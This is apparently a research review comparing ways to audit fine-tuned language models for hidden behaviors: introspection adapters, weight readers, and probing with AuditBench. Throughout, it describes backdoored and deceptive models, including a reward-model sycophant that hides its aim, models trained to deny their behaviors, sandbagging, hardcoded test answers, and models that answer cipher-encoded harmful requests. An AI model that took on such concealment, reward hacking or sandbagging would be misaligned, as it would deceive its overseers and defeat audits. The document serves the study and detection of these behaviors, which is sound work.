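| Qwen3-4B | None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | Hidden-topic | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | Headline | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The lowest grade is 1, so an average of 1.25 over 100 models means that at most 25 of them scored higher than that. The hidden-topic adapter for Qwen apparently extracts a little information from some news models, but far too little to be useful. The headline adapters do almost exactly as well on hidden topics as no adapter.

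The form of the answers doesn't explain this. The researchers asked each adapter the question it was trained on, and o4-mini then converted the answer into the required format. If the hidden-topic adapter had answered "dragon boat racing" for the Vancouver model, o4-mini could have written a headline about a dragon boat race, which would probably have scored above 1 even without most of the details. The rank of the weight changes probably doesn't explain it either, because the news models have rank-8 changes and the hidden-topic adapters did well on hidden-topic models of that rank.

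The failure is striking because a news model does have a topic, so "What topic have you been trained on?" is a reasonable question to ask it. The adapter had learned to find topics in models that imitate a fan of a topic when given a secret code, but this ability did not carry over to models that had learned a topic from news stories.

### New behaviors and new categories

A test model can have a new behavior from a category in the training data, or a behavior from a new category. For the hidden-topic adapter, a model whose hidden topic is Lady Gaga has a new behavior from a category in the training data, because thousands of the training models had other hidden topics. A news model's behavior belongs to a new category. An auditor who can't predict what someone did to a model needs a method that works on new categories.

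A model can differ from the training models in the subject of its behavior, the number of behaviors it has, the fine-tuning procedure, or the kind of sentence that correctly describes it. The procedure alone affects accuracy. AuditBench combines the same behaviors with four procedures, and the gains that Boëlle and colleagues report imply that their ordinary adapter was right in roughly 17% to 20% of answers for three procedures and about 8% for the fourth. A low score on an unfamiliar model therefore doesn't prove that the behavior caused the errors.

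The most direct test would be to leave one category out of the training set, keep the fine-tuning procedure the same, and see whether the adapter could describe models from the missing category. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters that each lacked one category, but used them to compare scores on AuditBench instead. Their evidence on unfamiliar behavior comes mainly from models that researchers, including some of the same team, had designed for earlier studies. Because these models differ from the training set in several ways at once, success on them is more impressive, but it is harder to tell why an adapter fails.

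Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important reason their adapter generalizes more broadly than DIT's. However, they compared model sizes on held-out behaviors from the training categories, so the comparison doesn't show how much size helps with new categories.

### A model with 52 behaviors and one aim

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its responses. A reward model can have biases; for instance, it might give higher scores to answers that contain a certain kind of phrase, whether or not the phrase is useful. The language model can then raise its score by exploiting the bias instead of giving better answers.

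In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it does so. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues later rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B, the main base model for the introspection adapter. The training used synthetic documents, then demonstrations of the behaviors, then DPO to suppress disclosure. The resulting model, known as the reward model sycophant, has 52 behaviors, all aimed at getting a high score from the reward model.

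Shenoy and colleagues attached their introspection adapter to this model and asked it 100 general questions about itself. Its answers included explicit admissions of 16 of the 52 behaviors with the adapter, and 2 without it. The sycophant's developers had trained 15 of the 16 behaviors directly. The other was a bias that the model had learned to exploit by generalizing from its training.

The adapter's answers in this test covered many of the sycophant's behaviors. Because its six training categories excluded the sandbagging and obscured malign models, every model it trained on had a single implanted behavior and a single correct description. Such training could have produced an adapter that repeats the same behavior in every answer about a model.

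The count is lenient, though, because a behavior counts if even one answer out of 100 is correct. A made-up habit is also more likely to match one of 52 behaviors on a list than a single label. The comparison with the unmodified sycophant doesn't rule out chance matches, because a model without the adapter may describe itself as an ordinary assistant and make few guesses. A stronger control would apply the adapter to a model without these behaviors and grade its answers against the same list.

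Many of the 52 behaviors are probably similar to the quirks in the adapter's training set. The 16 admissions are therefore mostly evidence about new behaviors of a roughly familiar category, although the model learned them through an unfamiliar procedure. The overall aim, which explains dozens of behaviors, is closer to a new category, and none of the answers stated it.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the aim was less salient than the behaviors it produced. Another possible reason is that the last stage of the sycophant's training, which was meant to prevent disclosure, suppressed statements about the aim more strongly than statements about individual habits. The adapter also got little practice describing aims in its own training. Some of the harmful roleplay labels include a motive, but a phrase like "to cause harm" is much simpler than an account of how a model exploits its reward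 model.

A list of 16 odd habits would give an auditor good reason to investigate the model further. But without knowing the aim that connects them, the auditor could not easily predict the other 36 habits or what the model would do in an untested situation.

### Covertly fine-tuned models

Nine of the test models comply with encrypted harmful requests and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. The adapter's training set contained no encrypted text and no models that had learned to stop refusing harmful requests.

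With the adapter attached, these models described the behavior correctly in only 7% to 28% of their answers, depending on the model, so an auditor who read a single answer would usually be misled. Shenoy and colleagues therefore collected 100 answers from each model and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize them. Claude read ten answers at a time and grouped those that described the same pattern. It then compared the summaries, favored patterns that appeared in several of them, and listed the five most likely behaviors. The researchers counted a success if any of the five was right.

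The researchers repeated the summary five times for each of the nine models, and 26 of the 45 attempts (57.8%) succeeded. The method identified seven of the nine models at least once, and about three quarters of the attempts on those seven succeeded.

This shows how a weak signal can become usable. At a rate of 7%, seven of 100 answers are correct, and if they are spread at random over ten groups of ten, they appear in about five of the groups. A false description that appears only once or twice is then easy to filter out. But this works only if the false answers vary more than the correct ones. If an adapter kept giving the same false description, the summary would make that description look more credible.

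Of the introspection adapter's successes on unfamiliar models, this is the best evidence that it can recognize a new kind of behavior. The behavior, the condition that reveals it and the fine-tuning data were all unlike anything in the training set, so the adapter could not have succeeded by matching the test model to a similar one from training.

The method might still have benefited from a general tendency to report harm. One hundred of the training models had harmful roles, and "I help with harmful requests" is a fairly natural guess about a model that seems dangerous in some way. A method that gets five guesses and often includes this one would sometimes be right without detecting anything specific. Running the same procedure on harmless models would show how often it makes this guess by default. Shenoy and colleagues mention, when discussing a different test, that they had no harmless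 Llama models to use as a control.

The variation between the nine models is some evidence that the adapter isn't just giving a default answer, since making the same guess about every model would produce similar rates. But the models also differ in their ciphers and in how well they learned the behavior, so the variation isn't conclusive.

### Behaviors already in the base model

Every test so far has involved a behavior that fine-tuning added to the base model. Goel and colleagues asked whether a more broadly trained adapter could also describe the base model itself. For example, they suggest asking which of the base model's behaviors its creators would find most concerning. The response would be hard to check for an ordinary base model because nobody knows the full answer.

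Shenoy and colleagues got around this problem by using a model from AuditBench, which had a known behavior, as the base. They fine-tuned copies of it to have harmful roles or backdoors, and trained an adapter without the DPO stage to report those additions. Then they removed the additions and applied the adapter to the AuditBench model alone.

They did this for two behaviors. One model always gives positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. The other writes code that is hardcoded to pass the tests for impossible programming problems, and presents it as a complete solution. Without an adapter, neither model had ever described its behavior when asked directly.

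With the adapter, the models described these behaviors in 8% and 10% of their answers. When the researchers instead trained an adapter on the ordinary base model and added the same behaviors afterwards, the rates were 22% and 26%.

The lower rates are understandable, because training discouraged these reports. For example, if the base model flatters Anthropic researchers and a fine-tuned copy also downplays fire risks, the correct answer in training mentions only the fire risks. The other copies flatter the researchers too, and their labels don't mention it either, so putting probability on an answer about flattery raises the adapter's loss for every model in the training set. An adapter that had learned to report only what distinguishes one copy from another would never mention the flattery. Shenoy and colleagues call the remaining 8% to 10% surprising, and take it as a sign that their adapters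 learn a fairly general way of reporting behavior.

This test also has no weight difference to describe. The model being examined is identical to the adapter's base model, so the right answer to "What did the fine-tuning change?" would be "nothing". If the reports are genuine, the adapter must be describing how the model behaves and not only how it differs from its base. A LoRAcle could not do this, because its input, the weight difference, would be all zeros.

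The size of the effect is uncertain. The test covers only two behaviors, and the 0% starting rate comes from the same models without an adapter, so it doesn't show how often the adapter would describe flattery or hardcoded tests in a model that has neither. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially since the judge is lenient about details.

It's also debatable whether both behaviors belong to new categories. Shenoy and colleagues chose them partly because they differ from the harmful roles and backdoors used in training. But giving positive feedback only to certain people has the same structure as a backdoor, with the user's identity as the trigger. The hardcoded tests don't resemble the training behaviors in such an obvious way. The two rates are close, so the resemblance to a backdoor doesn't seem to have made much difference, although two models are too few to be sure.

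### Traits learned from unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on these lists, and it also comes to prefer cats. Someone who read the training data would find only numbers, so a method that could find the trait in the weights would be especially useful here.

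*LoRAcles* reports that its weight-reading models can detect subtle changes such as subliminal learning. The abstract gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably they do so.

This test is demanding partly because, in the training data released with *LoRAcles*, the correct answers describe the contents of the web documents that a LoRA learned from. One answer is "Infrastructure repair and construction projects", and another summarizes advice on managing asthma. For a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers, a similar answer would be "sequences of numbers", which describes the data accurately but misses the preference for cats. To report the preference, a LoRAcle has to name an effect of the fine-tuning that does not appear in the training text.

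By this standard, subliminal learning is a new category for a LoRAcle, but the weight change itself may resemble those it was trained on. Subliminal fine-tuning that makes a model favor cats may change some of the same directions as fine-tuning on articles about cats. The LoRAcle would then be recognizing a subject in the weights, as it learned to do. One way to check would be to compare the direction tokens from the two kinds of fine-tuning.

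*LoRAcles* also acknowledges that its models currently describe only the most salient changes in behavior, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. A preference for cats could be one of the more prominent changes in a model fine-tuned on random numbers, because the numbers contain little else to learn. A LoRAcle would be more likely to miss the same preference if it were one of many changes in a model with a longer training history.

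## Can the methods name what triggers a hidden behavior?

An auditor who reads a description such as "this model brings up the NBA" learns what the model does but not when. To reproduce the behavior or work out which users it affects, the auditor also needs the trigger. DIT adapters can name a hidden behavior without its trigger, even when the trigger is an unfamiliar type, but they fail completely at naming the three-digit codes that trigger the behavior in the hidden-topic models. Some weight-reading models have named triggers that have a meaning, such as a request to fix spelling, but not reliably.

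### Behaviors behind an unfamiliar trigger

Every hidden-topic model used to train DIT has the same form of trigger, a code at the start of the prompt. To test whether the adapter depends on this form, Goel and colleagues built models whose trigger is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. In some models it must come at the start of the prompt, and in others it can be anywhere. They then asked the existing Qwen3-4B adapter for each model's topic, leaving out the trigger as usual.

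| Trigger | DIT average | Graded 5 | Graded 1 | Guess from ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start | 4.76 | 87% | 0% | 1.38 |
| Zero-width space at the start | 4.66 | 81% | 2% | 1.69 |
| Zero-width space anywhere | 4.58 | 78% | 4% | 2.31 |

The adapter does almost as well with the new triggers, and with 100 models per row the small drop could be due to chance. The last column gives the average grade when o4-mini guesses the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions without the trigger. Topics leak more from the models whose trigger is a zero-width space at a random position, and 21% of o4-mini's guesses for these models got the top grade. But the adapter got the top grade for 78% of the same models, so leaks can't explain most of its success.

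This result makes it unlikely that the adapter just learned to imitate the internal effect of the words "Your SEP code is", which open every trigger in its training set. That shortcut would probably not work on a model that responds to an invisible character. Goel and colleagues conclude that the adapter has learned a more general way to detect hidden behaviors. The generality is limited to the trigger, though, because the hidden behavior is still talking like a fan of some topic.

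### Naming the code

Goel and colleagues also trained new DIT adapters on the same weight differences to answer with the trigger's three digits instead of the topic. They trained one adapter for each of the five base models and tested each on 100 held-out models, and none of the 500 answers was right.

The result is consistent with random guessing, which would get an average of 0.5 codes right in 500 attempts and none right about 61% of the time. It also rules out an ability large enough to be useful, since adapters that were right even 1% of the time would have had a 99% chance of naming at least one code.

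Unfamiliar labels don't explain the failure. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so 4,660 training models with random codes would use each one four or five times on average, and nearly every held-out code would already have been a correct answer in training. In that respect, the task was easier than naming topics, where the adapter had to produce phrases that had never been labels in training.

The count includes only exact codes. An adapter that always got two of the three digits right would score zero, even though it would narrow an auditor's search from 1,000 codes to 27. It is also unknown whether more varied training models would help. Boëlle and colleagues reused the hidden-topic models to test weight averaging, but asked only for the topics.

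### Why a code may be hard to recover

Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a behavior. The model only has to produce some version of its learned behavior to report the topic, but to report the code, it may have to work backward from its own trigger detector to the input that activates it.

They compare this to a short program that computes a hash of its input, a fixed-length scramble of the text, and returns "yes" if the hash matches a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see that its possible outputs are "yes" and "no". But finding an input that produces "yes" is very difficult, because the program stores only a hash, and the hash function is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the hash to the input.

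The 500 wrong answers are an experimental result, but the explanation for them is a conjecture. Goel and colleagues call it speculation "to some degree" and say that recovering a trigger may not be harder. They did not examine how the models detect their codes or whether that process is difficult to reverse.

The analogy is also loose. Cryptographers design hash functions to be hard to invert, but fine-tuning has no such goal. And even when a secret is hashed, it is easy to find if it has only 1,000 possible values, by trying them all. The DIT adapter may fail because it can't search this way. It has to start its answer immediately, so it has no chance to test candidates.

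Goel and colleagues suggest combining introspection with search for this reason. In earlier competitions, search methods showed promise at finding the trigger for a known behavior. A DIT adapter could be used to identify the behavior, and a search program could then look for prompts that make the model mention the topic.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned to respond to their triggers but never learned to write them. The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for producing the fan's reply, which mentions the topic often, but the code appears only in the user's prompt. Shenoy and colleagues give a similar reason why their models trained on ciphers never named the cipher. This explanation and the one about reversing a detector could both be true, and no experiment distinguishes between them.

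Imperfect triggers probably explain less of the failure. In one of Goel's experiments, an AI agent investigating the models received the right code followed by a fixed suffix, 472. This did not switch on the behavior in some models, although any suffix should have worked. A model can therefore learn a narrower rule than its label describes. But most models revealed their topics when the researchers used the right code on 20 questions, so unreliable triggers can't explain a complete failure.

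### Triggers that have a meaning

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua et al., 2025) distinguishes semantic triggers from arbitrary ones, such as "the prompt ends in abc123". Many different prompts can convey a semantic trigger such as "the year is 2028". Semantic triggers can be more dangerous because they let a model behave well during testing and differently once deployed.

*LoRAcles* claims that its weight-reading models are the first tool with "non-trivial performance" at putting semantic triggers into words. The abstract gives no success rate, but model cards for development versions report tests on 20 held-out models with backdoors. The developers trained *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras* and related versions on different numbers of LoRAs.

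| Training LoRAs | Models with at least one correct answer | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 of 20 | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 3 of 20 | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 4 of 20 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 4 of 20 | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 3 of 20 | 6.2% |

More training data did not help these readers name triggers, although it raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench from 4.8% to 9.8%. The decline in the table may not be real. The percentages are consistent with four answers per model, or 80 in total, so the best and worst readers differ by only seven correct answers. According to the cards, results on such small test sets are noisy.

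A later version, trained with reinforcement learning, did better. In *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) called it the best reader so far. It named the trigger at least once for 12 of the 20 models, and 30% of its answers were correct. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the developer chose this version for its balanced results on the same tests. After five more training cycles, the number of models with a correct answer had fallen to seven.

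An auditor could use answers that are right 30% of the time by collecting many of them and testing each proposed trigger on the model. A proposed trigger is easy to check, unlike a description of a vague tendency.

Some of the answers judged correct may not name the trigger. The ablation series used the lenient judging instructions that Shenoy's group wrote for introspection adapters. If the reference answer described both the behavior and the trigger, an answer that named only the behavior could pass. The cards don't specify whether the reference answers included the behavior. They also don't report how often a reader would name the right trigger if it received another model's weights, so it isn't clear how many successes are plausible guesses.

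### Whether introspection adapters state the condition

The backdoor category that Shenoy and colleagues used to train their introspection adapter has both kinds of trigger. Some depend on the task, such as a request to fix spelling, and others on the form or wording of the prompt, such as whether it starts with "Hello!", contains an irrelevant statement about animals, or includes the string "straw_berry_jam_1010". The labels include the trigger condition, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." This trains the adapter to name triggers, which the DIT topic adapter is never trained to do.

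How often the method names the trigger is unknown, because the verbalization rate doesn't measure it. For the spelling model, a report that said only "I introduce spelling errors" would probably pass, since it identifies the right category of behavior. A report that named the right behavior but the wrong trigger would probably pass too.

The DPO stage may also do too little to train the adapter to include the trigger. The judge gives 7 points to a report that is mostly correct but lacks an important detail, and 7 is the minimum for the preferred report in a pair. In what looks like an example from the preference data published with *LoRAcle*, the preferred answer for a model with a backdoor describes replies written as courtroom scenes but doesn't mention when the model writes them. A complete label can still be preferred over an incomplete report when both are in the same pair, so the training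 doesn't consistently favor leaving out the trigger.

Tests on unfamiliar models provide some indirect evidence. The adapter's descriptions of the nine covertly fine-tuned models mentioned that they comply with harmful requests, but left out that the requests have to be in cipher. In one summary that the judge marked as correct, the matching prediction was that the model follows instructions without questioning whether they are ethical or legal. An auditor who tested this prediction with harmful requests in plain English would see the model refuse, and might wrongly dismiss the description.

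Shenoy and colleagues don't find this omission surprising, because the cipher names appeared only in users' messages. This explains the missing names well, but it is a weaker explanation for the failure to mention encryption at all, because the models also learned to write encrypted answers themselves.

The adapter can also produce a condition that is specific and wrong. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version trained on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, to two models that Jordan Taylor and colleagues had built for an exercise in detecting it. One model underperforms in general and the other only on hacking challenges. A typical report described a model that answered questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password. Both details match the kind of examples used to train the adapter. It seems to have recognized something like sandbagging and then filled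 in a familiar condition, so a detailed trigger in a report isn't good evidence that the adapter has detected one.

### Does meaning explain the difference?

Semantic triggers are plausibly easier to name because a language model can already recognize something like a request to fix spelling and describe it in words. Fine-tuning only has to connect this existing concept to a new response, and a describer may be able to find the concept in the weights. A LoRAcle may have a particular advantage, because most of its direction tokens encode which inputs a change responds to. A code such as 432, by contrast, is an arbitrary combination of digits that the model probably did not represent as a single concept before fine-tuning.

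The results so far don't establish this explanation. The 0% for codes and the 6% to 30% for backdoors come from different describers, base models and training procedures. The scoring also differs, since a code has to match exactly, while the lenient judge may accept an approximate description of a backdoor.

Semantic triggers can also be easier to guess from the behavior. If a model adds spelling mistakes, a request to fix spelling is an obvious candidate, but nobody could guess from a topic such as beekeeping which three-digit code is paired with it. Arbitrary strings can have the same problem, because Shenoy and colleagues chose a behavior related to the trigger for about half of the triggers that depend on a prompt's form or wording.

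Qin and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. They assumed the auditor already knew the behavior, and they searched the model's internal features for the trigger using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into more interpretable parts. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In one simple case, the model refused with the words "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and the two strongest features concerned fruit and harvests. The result held when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". In a comment under *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, the reader StefanHex pointed out that the features could still have come from the rest of the trained refusal instead of the trigger.

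Arbitrary triggers can also be recovered in principle. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) found that models with hidden backdoors tend to memorize the data used to implant them, so techniques for extracting memorized text can make a model output examples of its backdoor, including the trigger. The paper's scanner also uses distinctive patterns that appear in the model's attention and output probabilities when a trigger is present. The hidden-topic models may have memorized less, since they were never trained to produce the user's prompt. But the success of extraction suggests that recovering a trigger can depend as much on how the model learned it as on whether it has a meaning.

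Shenoy's backdoor models would allow a more direct test, because they include both kinds of trigger and were fine-tuned in similar ways. Researchers could select the models whose behavior gives no hint of the trigger, ask the same adapter about each, and grade only the trigger it reports. If the adapter named spelling requests but not strings like "straw_berry_jam_1010", the likely reason would be that the spelling requests have meaning. If it named neither, its apparent success with semantic triggers would more likely have come from guessing the trigger from the behavior.

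## How do they compare with questioning and testing the fine-tuned model?

Behavioral probing requires only a way to send prompts to the fine-tuned model, so training an adapter or a weight reader makes sense only if it reveals things that probing misses. DIT clearly does so when a secret code hides the behavior. The evidence is weaker on AuditBench, where introspection adapters beat the best probing tool by six percentage points, but a revised version of the benchmark reports a probing score only one point below theirs.

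### Probing the hidden-topic models

Goel and colleagues compared DIT with two simple ways of probing their hidden-topic models. In the first, they asked the model directly, "What topic were you trained on?" In the second, they sent it 20 open-ended questions, similar to those from fine-tuning but in different styles, to see whether the topic came up. o4-mini then guessed the topic from the replies to each test. They also repeated both tests with the model's secret code in front of every question. The table gives the average grades on a scale of 1 to 5.

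| Base model | Direct question | 20 questions | Direct question with code | 20 questions with code | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.79 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 3.12 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

Without the code, both probes fail on most models. For Qwen3-4B, the 20 questions led to a top grade for three of the 100 models, compared with 87 for DIT. The questions did best on Qwen3-1.7B, with 12 top grades, so some topics show up in ordinary replies.

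Asking 20 questions with the code works about as well as DIT, because the code turns the behavior on. If 20 replies on unrelated subjects all mention basketball, o4-mini can easily guess the topic. Both methods score around 4.7 out of 5 on most base models, so DIT could not do much better. Goel and colleagues included this test to check that the models had learned their topics. An auditor couldn't use it without already knowing the code. On the two smallest models, the questions with the code beat DIT by 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the DIT adapter missed some topics that those models had learned.

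### Why twenty questions is a small budget

Twenty prompts are very few for a serious audit. Suppose a model without its code still mentions its topic in one reply out of 100. Twenty replies would include at least one mention only 18% of the time, while 500 replies would include one 99% of the time. Fine-tuning the 4,760 hidden-topic models for Qwen3-4B took about 38 hours on an H100. With the same compute, an auditor could probably generate millions of short replies.

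However, more questions help only if the model sometimes reveals its topic. Goel and colleagues also tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could write its own prompts, send them to both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and compare the replies. With 20 prompts, it did worse than the fixed questions. With 100 prompts on the Qwen3-4B models, it still did poorly, and it was improving so slowly that hundreds more would probably not have been enough. When the researchers told the agent the code, it soon found most of the topics, so it could recognize a topic and had failed earlier because it didn't have the code.

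Goel's group suggest that the agent did worse than the fixed questions because its questions were less like the ones from fine-tuning, which the fixed questions closely resemble. They think the penalty for revealing a topic without the code makes accidental mentions even rarer on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. If so, an auditor who tries unusual questions may be less likely to see the topic than one who asks ordinary ones.

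### Probing the news models

The news models have no secret trigger, so probing them is much easier. Asking directly about the headline still fails, and 20 differently worded requests for a summary of the training stories scored only 1.98 for Qwen3-4B and 2.25 for Gemma3-4B. The researchers then used the prompt from fine-tuning and had o4-mini summarize the resulting story. This method scored 3.65 and 4.11, compared with 4.22 and 4.56 for DIT.

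The story summaries differ from DIT's mostly in their details. On Gemma3-4B, 90 of the 100 story summaries got a 4 or 5, almost the same as DIT's 91, but only 25 got a 5, compared with 66 for DIT. Goel and colleagues explain that a generated story contains details that aren't in the headline, and o4-mini sometimes includes them in its guess.

An auditor might close this gap by generating 20 stories and keeping only what they have in common. A detail that appears in only one story, such as a crowd of 10,000 spectators, probably isn't part of the headline. The researchers summarized only one story per model, so it's unclear how much of DIT's advantage would remain. On the other hand, their probe used the exact prompt from fine-tuning, which an outside auditor might not know.

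### How AuditBench tests an auditor

The hidden-topic models conceal their behavior when the code is missing, but they were not trained to deny it under questioning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to deny their behaviors when questioned. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors. Some of these, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

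The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Only the second group was trained on descriptions of its own behavior.

To train the models to deny the behavior, the researchers first had an automated attacker try to get confessions out of a model playing the same role. Another model then rewrote the confessions to remove the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning used the rewritten replies as examples to imitate. KTO also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and the resulting models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training denial gives 56 models.

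An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model. It can set the system prompt, send messages and hold longer conversations. After generating 25,000 tokens, it must make ten predictions, and it succeeds if at least one is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model, or 896 times for each tool they tested.

The agent keeps its ordinary chat access when it gets an additional tool, so a score for an introspection adapter measures the adapter and questioning together.

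### The scores

The most successful probing tools change how the agent can prompt the model. Text completion gives the model the start of a text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. Prefilling fixes the first words of the reply. In the versions that Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded, an auxiliary model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results.

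| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Best other tool | 53% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Best earlier tool that looks inside the model | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
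| None | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

The first three rows come from the introspection adapter paper of April 2026, and the others from the revised version of *AuditBench*. The adapter clearly leads in the April comparison, but text completion comes within one point of that score in the revised results. The two sets of results may not use exactly the same procedure, and only testing the adapter under the revised version would settle how the methods rank.

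A one-point difference means nothing here. The 896 runs cover only 56 models and 14 behaviors, and runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so even a six-point lead is less certain than it would be with 896 independent runs. Each group also had some opportunity to favor its own tools. Shenoy and colleagues used six training categories because that gave the best overall results in their tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. The adapter seems to help much more than ordinary chat alone, but it may be no better than the best way of probing.

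Success rates also vary widely between models. Scaffolded text completion succeeds on 58.0% of runs overall. On models that learned from documents, it succeeds on 86.6% of runs after supervised denial training and 82.6% after KTO, which implies only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its behavior tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and then had KTO, no tool in the revised results beats ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

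Adapters may have different weaknesses from text completion. Boëlle and colleagues found that an ordinary adapter for Qwen3-14B hardly helped on models whose training combined documents with KTO. Text completion does very well on such models, at least when they are based on Llama. If both results hold on the same base model, an auditor would find more by using both tools than by using only the one with the higher average score.

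### Why an accurate tool may not help an agent

Without the agent, the introspection adapter produced at least one correct statement about 50 of the 56 models (89%). This measure is lenient, but the result suggests that the adapter's output often contains the correct description, even though the agent finds the behavior in only 59% of runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call the tool-to-agent gap, with other tools. Sometimes the agent hardly uses a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals some behaviors in document-trained models, but the agent succeeded on these only about 15% of the time with the ordinary version. Both versions use the same technique, but the scaffolded one writes the varied prompts for the agent.

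A tool can also distract the agent. One tool supplies summaries of 50 conversations generated by Petri, an automated system for testing models. Agents that read these summaries sent about a third as many test prompts as agents with only chat. They found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Overall, the summaries lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. With a tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty, the rate was only 22.3%, because the altered models often claimed bad behavior that they didn't have.

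Finally, the agent may see the right evidence and misunderstand it. In the model that writes hardcoded answers to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of such problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for hardcoded answers. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

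Introspection adapters partly avoid this last problem because they describe the behavior in a sentence, so the agent doesn't have to work it out from clues. The agent still has to decide which of many sentences to believe, but it can test them on the model. With ten predictions, it can also succeed even if several are wrong.

Probing can reveal things that a description would probably leave out. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely detects this through ordinary chat. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the trigger. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

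### LoRAcles on AuditBench

The abstract of *LoRAcles* claims state-of-the-art results on AuditBench but gives no score and doesn't describe the procedure. ceselder reports that a development version gave at least one correct answer for 48.2% of the models, and that 13.1% of all its answers were correct. These figures are not directly comparable with the introspection adapter's 59%.

The development version reads Qwen3-14B models, whereas the 59% comes from Llama 3.3 70B. It answers each of three questions twice, which gives it six attempts per model instead of ten. No agent chats with the model, follows up on answers or discards implausible ones. These differences probably make the LoRAcle's task harder. However, the developer picked this version because of its AuditBench results.

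The score also varies between tests. ceselder reports that the reader with 32 directions per set scored 48.2% (27 of the 56 models) in one test and 35.7% (20 models) in another. The test with the higher score used the same input format as training, so the format may explain part of the difference and chance the rest.

The simplest fair comparison would give the AuditBench agent LoRAcle answers as a tool and run the agent on the Llama models. This test is possible because *LoRAcles* includes a reader for Llama 3.3 70B, and the claim in the abstract may refer to such a test. Until the score and procedure are clear, there is no good basis for ranking LoRAcles above or below introspection adapters.

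### How the reference description changes the score

All of these scores depend on the wording of the reference answer, which the judge treats as correct. For example, one model subtly prefers Russia's interests in policy discussions. If the reference answer is that specific, an answer about general political bias may fail. With a shorter reference answer, "has political opinions," the same answer will pass, and so might an answer about opposing AI regulation, which is a different AuditBench behavior.

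Loose paraphrases can multiply a LoRAcle's scores by roughly 1.3 to 2.5. Even the smallest factor would raise 48.2% to about 63%, above the introspection adapter's score, without making the reader any better. Comparing projects therefore requires the same models, descriptions and judge instructions.

Ten guesses also let an agent include default answers such as flattery, which would sometimes be right. A useful control would be an agent that makes ten guesses without contacting the model. Its score would show how much of the 35.5% for ordinary chat comes from evidence.

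### Analyzing the weights without a trained reader

Singular value decomposition requires no training, so an auditor could try to interpret the strongest components of a weight difference directly. Swadha and colleagues tested a version of this, called a weight lens, on three LoRAs for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They took the strongest output directions of each LoRA's changes to two kinds of matrix and looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each direction favored.

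For each LoRA, most of the game's command words came first on at least one list. But the same words came first for all three LoRAs, so an auditor couldn't use them to learn how one LoRA differed from another. With 28 layers, two matrices per layer and two signs for every direction, there are more than a hundred lists even if the auditor keeps only one direction per matrix, so almost any plausible word may come first on one of them. The researchers tried subtracting the average of the three LoRAs, but that didn't solve the problem. The same group extracted much more specific keywords from their skill adapters, but they had thousands of those, so they could estimate what the adapters had in common.

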